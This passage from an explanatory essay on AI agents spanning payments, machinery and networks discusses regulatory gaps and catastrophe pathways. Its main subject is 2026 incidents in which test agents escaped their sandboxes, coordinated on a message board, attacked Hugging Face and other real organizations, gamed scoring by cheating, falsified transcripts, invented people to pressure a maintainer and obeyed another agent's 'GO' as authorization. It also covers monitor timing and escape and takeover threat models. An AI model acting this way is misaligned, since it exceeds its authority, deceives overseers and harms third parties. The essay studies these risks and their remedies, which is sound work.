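| Payment account | Second Payment Services Directive | Since January 2018; lawmakers agreed on the outline of a replacement in November 2025 |
| Freezer and controller | Machinery Directive, then Machinery Regulation | The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Injury or damage from a defective product | New Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

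The AI Act comes closest to covering the whole process, but its strictest duties depend on what a system is used for. Paying repair bills and setting a food freezer's temperature probably aren't high-risk uses, but selecting job applicants is. An agent that hires staff, as the San Francisco shop's agent did, could therefore fall under those duties because of that one task. Classifying systems by use is awkward for a general-purpose agent, because its owner may give it a new kind of work at any time.

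Payment law focuses on whether the customer consented. It also lets licensed companies start payments on a customer's behalf, which gives European developers a lawful route that most US banks don't offer. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. This check would not catch the mistake at the cold store, because the agent chose the wrong supplier but used the correct account for that supplier.

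The Machinery Regulation deals mainly with danger to people. It requires manufacturers to protect control systems against foreseeable attacks. A person who substantially modifies a machine, even by digital means, takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires additional protection. Connecting an agent that can only warm up fish probably wouldn't meet this test, but connecting one that could alter the pressure limits of an ammonia system might.

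The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that an agent's developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. But the directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for business. The importer therefore couldn't use it to claim for the fish, and the wholesaler couldn't use it to recover the misdirected €1,800, but a worker injured by leaking ammonia could use it. Free software supplied outside a business is exempt, which may protect volunteers who write code for projects like OpenClaw.

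The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Claims outside the directive, including the importer's, depend on contracts and national law.

### Is any authority responsible for the whole process?

Critics of sector-by-sector regulation argue that nobody is responsible for an agent that crosses sectors. The freezer case illustrates their argument well. A financial supervisor would find that the bank followed a valid instruction. A machinery inspector would find that the controller applied an authorized setting and endangered nobody. A data-protection authority might find no misuse of personal data. Each could correctly close its case, even though one misreading caused both losses.

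The problem is worse when the steps are months apart, as in the fraud with planted memories. An authority that examined only the June payment would miss the March email that caused it.

Authorities with broader powers also have gaps in what they cover. The EU's AI Office can supervise an agent when the same company makes the agent and its general-purpose model, but its role is to check compliance with the AI Act, not to settle payment disputes. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices in many industries, but banks are largely outside its jurisdiction.

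Defenders of sector regulation reply that the hazards are specific to each sector, whatever software is used. A food inspector knows how long fish can safely stay above −18 °C, and EU rules already require cold stores to record the air temperature around quick-frozen food. An independent alarm on the thermometer would catch a wrong setting, whether it came from an agent, an employee or a broken switch. A new authority for agents would have to learn about refrigeration, payments and traffic, and would probably know less about each than the existing inspectors.

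The SEC's inquiry into Knight Capital supports this argument, because the SEC understood stock markets and had the power to investigate. But the disaster happened within one firm and one market. If the same program had also controlled a chemical plant, the SEC wouldn't have been the right body to investigate the plant.

The critics are mostly right about supervision, but they go too far if they mean that nobody is legally responsible. The importer can sue the wholesaler for the thawed fish, and a court can hear evidence about the email, the model and the controller together. But a court acts only after the damage, and only if someone can afford to sue and obtain the logs.

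A modest remedy would be to let sector regulators keep their rules but name one of them to lead the investigation when an agent causes harm across several systems. The lead investigator would need the power to obtain records from the developer, the bank and the machine operator. Transport investigators already examine accidents that involve several companies' equipment without taking over regulation of all of it. This would work for agents only if the companies had kept logs that an investigator could link to one another.

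## Could such a system cause a catastrophe?

The cold store's worst night cost €41,800, and nobody was hurt. A catastrophe would mean something like thousands of deaths, or a whole region without power, water or payments for weeks. An agent process could contribute to a catastrophe in three ways. A person could use a widely connected agent to do harm, either by directing their own or by hijacking somebody else's. An agent could pursue a goal its operators didn't intend. Or many agents built on the same model could fail together.

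Each pathway needs several conditions to hold, and it can't be more likely than the least likely of them.

| Pathway | Condition | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A person directs or hijacks an agent | Attackers use AI agents or take over other people's | Observed in use |
| | The agent can operate dangerous equipment | Shown in a test |
| | It acts before defenders can respond | Partly shown in a test |
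| | The damage spreads to many sites and lasts | Conjectured |
| An agent pursues an unintended goal | It takes steps its operators didn't want | Observed in use |
| | It gains access nobody gave it | Shown in tests, against real companies |
| | It outlasts a determined effort to stop it | Conjectured |
| | Its actions cause harm on a large scale | Conjectured |
| Many agents fail together | Many agents with real powers run on one model | Observed in use |
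| | One harmful trigger reaches most of them within hours | Conjectured |
| | They react to it in the same way | Partly shown in a test |
| | The failures combine into something worse than their sum | Conjectured |

The evidence about unauthorized access comes mostly from the summer of 2026, when agents that were taking cybersecurity tests attacked organizations outside the tests.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

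In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must exploit a program to retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

The tasks included 198 that no model had ever answered correctly, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to contact one another and reach the internet. The most active agents ran on an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

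OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials for its messaging platform and some private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

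Many of the agents already had the right flag, but they had obtained it by cheating and expected the scoring program to check for that. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

The agents also organized themselves to some extent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results could help the others. Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

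Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Others hesitated and then went ahead. One agent paused because its task didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

Two OpenAI findings suggest that its ordinary products are safer. When it gave the models ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These are the company's own measurements, and it tested the monitoring on an incident it had already studied. A hundredfold improvement may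 also be too small at large scale. If it reduced a failure rate from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a million runs a day would still produce ten failures.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which wiped an earlier message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

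Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and report that the company made no important redactions beyond those they mention. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's planned remedies will work, because the team didn't examine them.

### Breaches in other companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, beginning in April. The prompts incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

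The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

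The model that stopped was also the newest. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it rightly adds that three uncontrolled cases aren't enough to establish a trend.

Anthropic's first account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a fault in the model's own aims or conduct. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment failures. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation is more convincing because, although a sealed test environment would have prevented the breaches, its absence doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing a real target.

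Anthropic also tested a possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. So rewarding a model for cheating can produce this behavior, although the experiment doesn't prove that such rewards caused the real incidents.

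The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in late July. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, spread across ten runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 acted without authorization in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. These runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

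In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the 19 actions, but warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through people's vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

About one run in 12 went wrong at AISI, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. The difference probably comes more from the test conditions than from the models, because AISI gave every run open internet access. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary use, because these agents had instructions to break into something and lacked the usual safeguards.

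### What the developers changed

OpenAI quarantined the internal model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or tests. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

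Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It built a program that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. They must also tell the model what it is not allowed to do, because a statement such as "you have no internet access" may be false.

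AISI is adding live monitoring and will require a specific reason for internet access. In October, US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing such test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

Meanwhile, the models have become more capable. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built a simulated corporate network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

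Nobody was defending the network, however. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team.

### From networks to machines

An agent that breaks into an office network can steal data, but it usually has to affect equipment to injure people. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US technology contractor, tested that step in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory. The laboratory's hundreds of devices included real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

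AI models met all eight of Booz Allen's attack objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run they found a robotic arm and moved it. In another they went from breaching the network's outer boundary to acting inside its control zone in just over 16 minutes. If a factory's security team had OpenAI's 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, models working at that speed could reach the control zone before the time ran out.

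InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that a person had to approve each use of a security flaw and each action with a physical effect, so the study doesn't show what the models would have done without permission. This matters more for an agent pursuing an unintended goal than for deliberate attacks, since a criminal would approve everything.

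Firewalls and network separation delayed or blocked some actions. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models found a way around the obstacle.

The models also found that one supervisory system already had working connections to 14 devices, including every PLC they had identified. So an agent with few credentials can still gain wide reach if it gets into a plant's own control system.

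Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings, since it promotes its own product for countering AI-powered attacks in a press release about them. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the company chose the objectives and the environment and didn't name the models, and that outsiders would have to repeat the work to show how widely the results apply.

A 2026 experiment by Forescout had a more modest result, because the AI needed a lot of help from experts. Forescout sells security products for industrial networks, so it too can profit from customers' fear of attacks, which makes its modest result somewhat more credible. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, since a model may do well in one plant and struggle with unfamiliar equipment in another.

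Another security company, Frenos, tested how well AI models could plan infrastructure attacks, without using real equipment. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, did so in 36.2%. Some plans omitted critical steps or assumed access that the attacker wouldn't have. Frenos said its study didn't show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

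Outside laboratories, an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of Mexican government organizations and find a possible route into a water system. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. Attackers did disrupt water utilities in at least seven US states over six months in 2026, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI. Yeni Şafak also mentions hackers in France who tampered with supermarkets' refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires.

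These cases show that people can already cause physical damage through a network, and the laboratory results suggest that AI will let more people do it, and do it faster. But every known attack has been far smaller than a catastrophe.

### A million agents and one trigger

Suppose a million agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. The expected number of failures is

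$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 100\ \text{a day}$$

Suppose there are a million agents, and an average of 100 fail each day. If the failures are independent, the daily total will nearly always be between 70 and 130, which repair firms, banks and insurers can plan for. But if all the agents share a weakness, one trigger could make most of them fail in the same hour. If it affected 60% of them, 600,000 would fail.

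Even a weak link between agents makes the total much less predictable. If $N$ is the number of agents, $p$ is each agent's daily chance of failure and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the standard deviation (a measure of how far the daily total typically strays from its average) is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

If failures are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is about 10 failures a day. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is about 1,000. The average is 100 a day in both cases, so a company that reports only its average failure rate tells its insurer very little about the worst day.

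A shared trigger could be a faulty model update, a date that the model handles badly, or a false report that many agents read. The provider can limit the reach of a bad update by giving it to 1% of agents first, which would expose 10,000 agents instead of a million, but this doesn't help with a false report on a popular website.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that agents can misbehave together. While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. But these agents had similar tasks and persuaded one another. They were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, most of which never used the board. The incident shows that bad behaviour can spread among agents that communicate, but it is weaker evidence that agents with no contact would all react to one trigger in the same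 way.

Whether a shared failure becomes a catastrophe also depends on what the agents control. If 600,000 agents each mistakenly paid €120, the loss would be large, at €72 million, but banks could trace most of the payments and perhaps recover some of the money.

Some systems, however, can absorb failures only up to a threshold. If the same 600,000 agents each switched on a 2-kilowatt heater at once, they would add 1.2 gigawatts of demand. The grid should cope, because operators in continental Europe keep fast reserves for a sudden shortfall of about 3 gigawatts. A hundred independent failures a day would never come near that limit. But with three million agents and the same 60% failure rate, the extra demand would be 3.6 gigawatts, which is more than those reserves are meant to cover.

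No known agents control that many heaters, and operators have other emergency measures. Separate limits on each agent wouldn't prevent such an event, though, because every agent would be doing something ordinary.

### Would an agent still need people to cooperate?

One person can rarely cause a very large disaster. A plan that involves money, vehicles and industrial equipment usually needs clerks, drivers and engineers, and any of them may refuse or call the police. The concern is that an agent with access to the systems that control all three could do most of these people's jobs itself.

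Suppose a harmful plan needs $n$ people, and each independently has a probability $r$ of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If a plan needs 20 people and each has a 10% chance of refusing, there is about a 12% chance that nobody refuses. If an agent replaces 18 of them, that chance rises to 81%. The real effect may be smaller, because people often don't know what they are helping with. For example, a driver who redirects a van full of fish may be helping with the plan but sees only an address.

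The summer's incidents support part of this argument. AISI's agent needed a maintainer's consent, and the maintainer stopped it by refusing. At Hugging Face, the agents didn't need anyone's consent. Some agents refused to join, but that didn't protect the company because others could do the same work.

Defenders of a less alarming view have four main replies.

A bank's payment limit or a machine's safety interlock may still stop an agent that can order payments or machine movements. If an action has to pass four independent safeguards and each one misses 10% of harmful actions, only one harmful action in 10,000 gets past them all. The local setting that stopped Booz Allen's motor was one such safeguard. But the calculation fails when the safeguards share a weakness, such as one administrator's password or one model that does all the reviewing. The agents at Hugging Face combined several flaws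 to get past barriers that might each have seemed adequate.

A long attack gives defenders time to notice it. A security team has a reasonable chance of noticing an attack that takes 15 hours, but much less chance with one that takes 16 minutes. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, and AISI ended its test within about an hour of the first alert, but neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything, although the earliest breach dated from April.

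**Slow physical processes.** Conditions in freezers, reservoirs and large buildings change slowly, so a person has time to act even after the agent has chosen a bad setting. This is a strong argument against a catastrophe in those systems, but it is weak for power grids or fast machinery, where damage can occur in seconds. It also depends on somebody seeing the true conditions, and an attacker who controls the operators' screens may be able to hide the change until it is too late.

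AI systems need people to supply electricity, repair computers and make chips. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number to open an account, but failed after trying several ways to get money for it. It then found a free email service that didn't require one. An agent with its own payment account could have bought the number, so each new system an agent can act through makes it less dependent on people.

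The need for power and repairs will last longer. It makes a permanent takeover by software hard to imagine with present technology, because people could eventually cut the power or stop the repairs. It offers less protection against a brief disaster, because a terrorist who used an agent to cause a blackout wouldn't care whether the agent survived it, and an agent that had misunderstood its task might not consider whether it would survive.

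Given these replies, a catastrophe is considerably less likely than the number of an agent's connections would suggest. The safeguards built into machines seem the most reliable, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. The other replies become weaker as agents work faster and their owners give them more access.

### Separate services or one agent

If wide reach is the danger, society could avoid it by not building such agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent and could instead be a collection of services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited resources and then delivers its result. Other services can test the result or develop new services. The collection could become extremely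 capable without any one service having a lasting goal of its own in the world.

At the cold store, one service would diagnose the freezer, another would find repair firms and a third would plan the van's route. The manager or a simple program would decide what to do with the results. No service would have both the mailbox and the payment key, so someone who misled one service could do less harm.

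The usual reply is that customers will prefer unified agents because they are more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen had already made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that systems that act for themselves will outperform those that only advise, partly because people are slow. With separate services at the cold store, someone would have had to be awake at two in the morning to connect the repairer's arrival time with the van's.

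The products of 2026 mostly support Drexler's critics. OpenClaw and Muse attract users by remembering their affairs and acting across their accounts. But Drexler's idea survives inside and around these products, and the companies have unified memory and planning more than the authority to act. Coordinators give narrow jobs to sub-agents, payment systems check each purchase separately, and many banks offer agents only read-only data.

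The Hugging Face incident complicates Drexler's case in another way. OpenAI had given each agent one limited task and meant to keep the agents apart, but hundreds of them still worked together. OpenAI thinks this may have come from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. These were general-purpose agents that pursued hard tasks with great persistence, not the narrow services Drexler had in mind. Even so, dividing work among separate systems makes it safer only if something other than their own good behaviour keeps them apart.

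Drexler was probably right that separate services would be safer and could do much of what people want from AI. His picture looks less accurate as a forecast of what companies would sell.

### The condition with the weakest evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The three pathways fit these categories fairly well, though agents failing together would be both a malfunction and a systemic risk. According to the report, current systems lack the abilities to pose a risk of loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

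The report appeared in February, before the intrusions. The intrusions are a reason to take its warning about autonomy more seriously, because agents worked for days, coordinated and broke into real companies without instructions to attack them. They don't overturn its judgement on loss of control, because OpenAI and AISI were able to stop the runs once they understood what was happening.

For all three pathways, the evidence is weakest on scale. Nobody has shown that damage from one agent or many would spread across many organizations and last despite efforts to contain and repair it. The known intrusions by agents reached a handful of organizations. The attacks that damaged utilities, which may not have involved AI, caused outages that people could repair.

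This lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring. Nobody can safely run the full experiment, and the models involved in July's attacks are weaker than the ones AISI tested later in the year. A simulation could still test part of the question by connecting a bank, a power grid and a water utility, each with its own safeguards and human defenders. The tests so far have been much narrower. AISI's hardened network represented one company, and Booz Allen's laboratory one factory.
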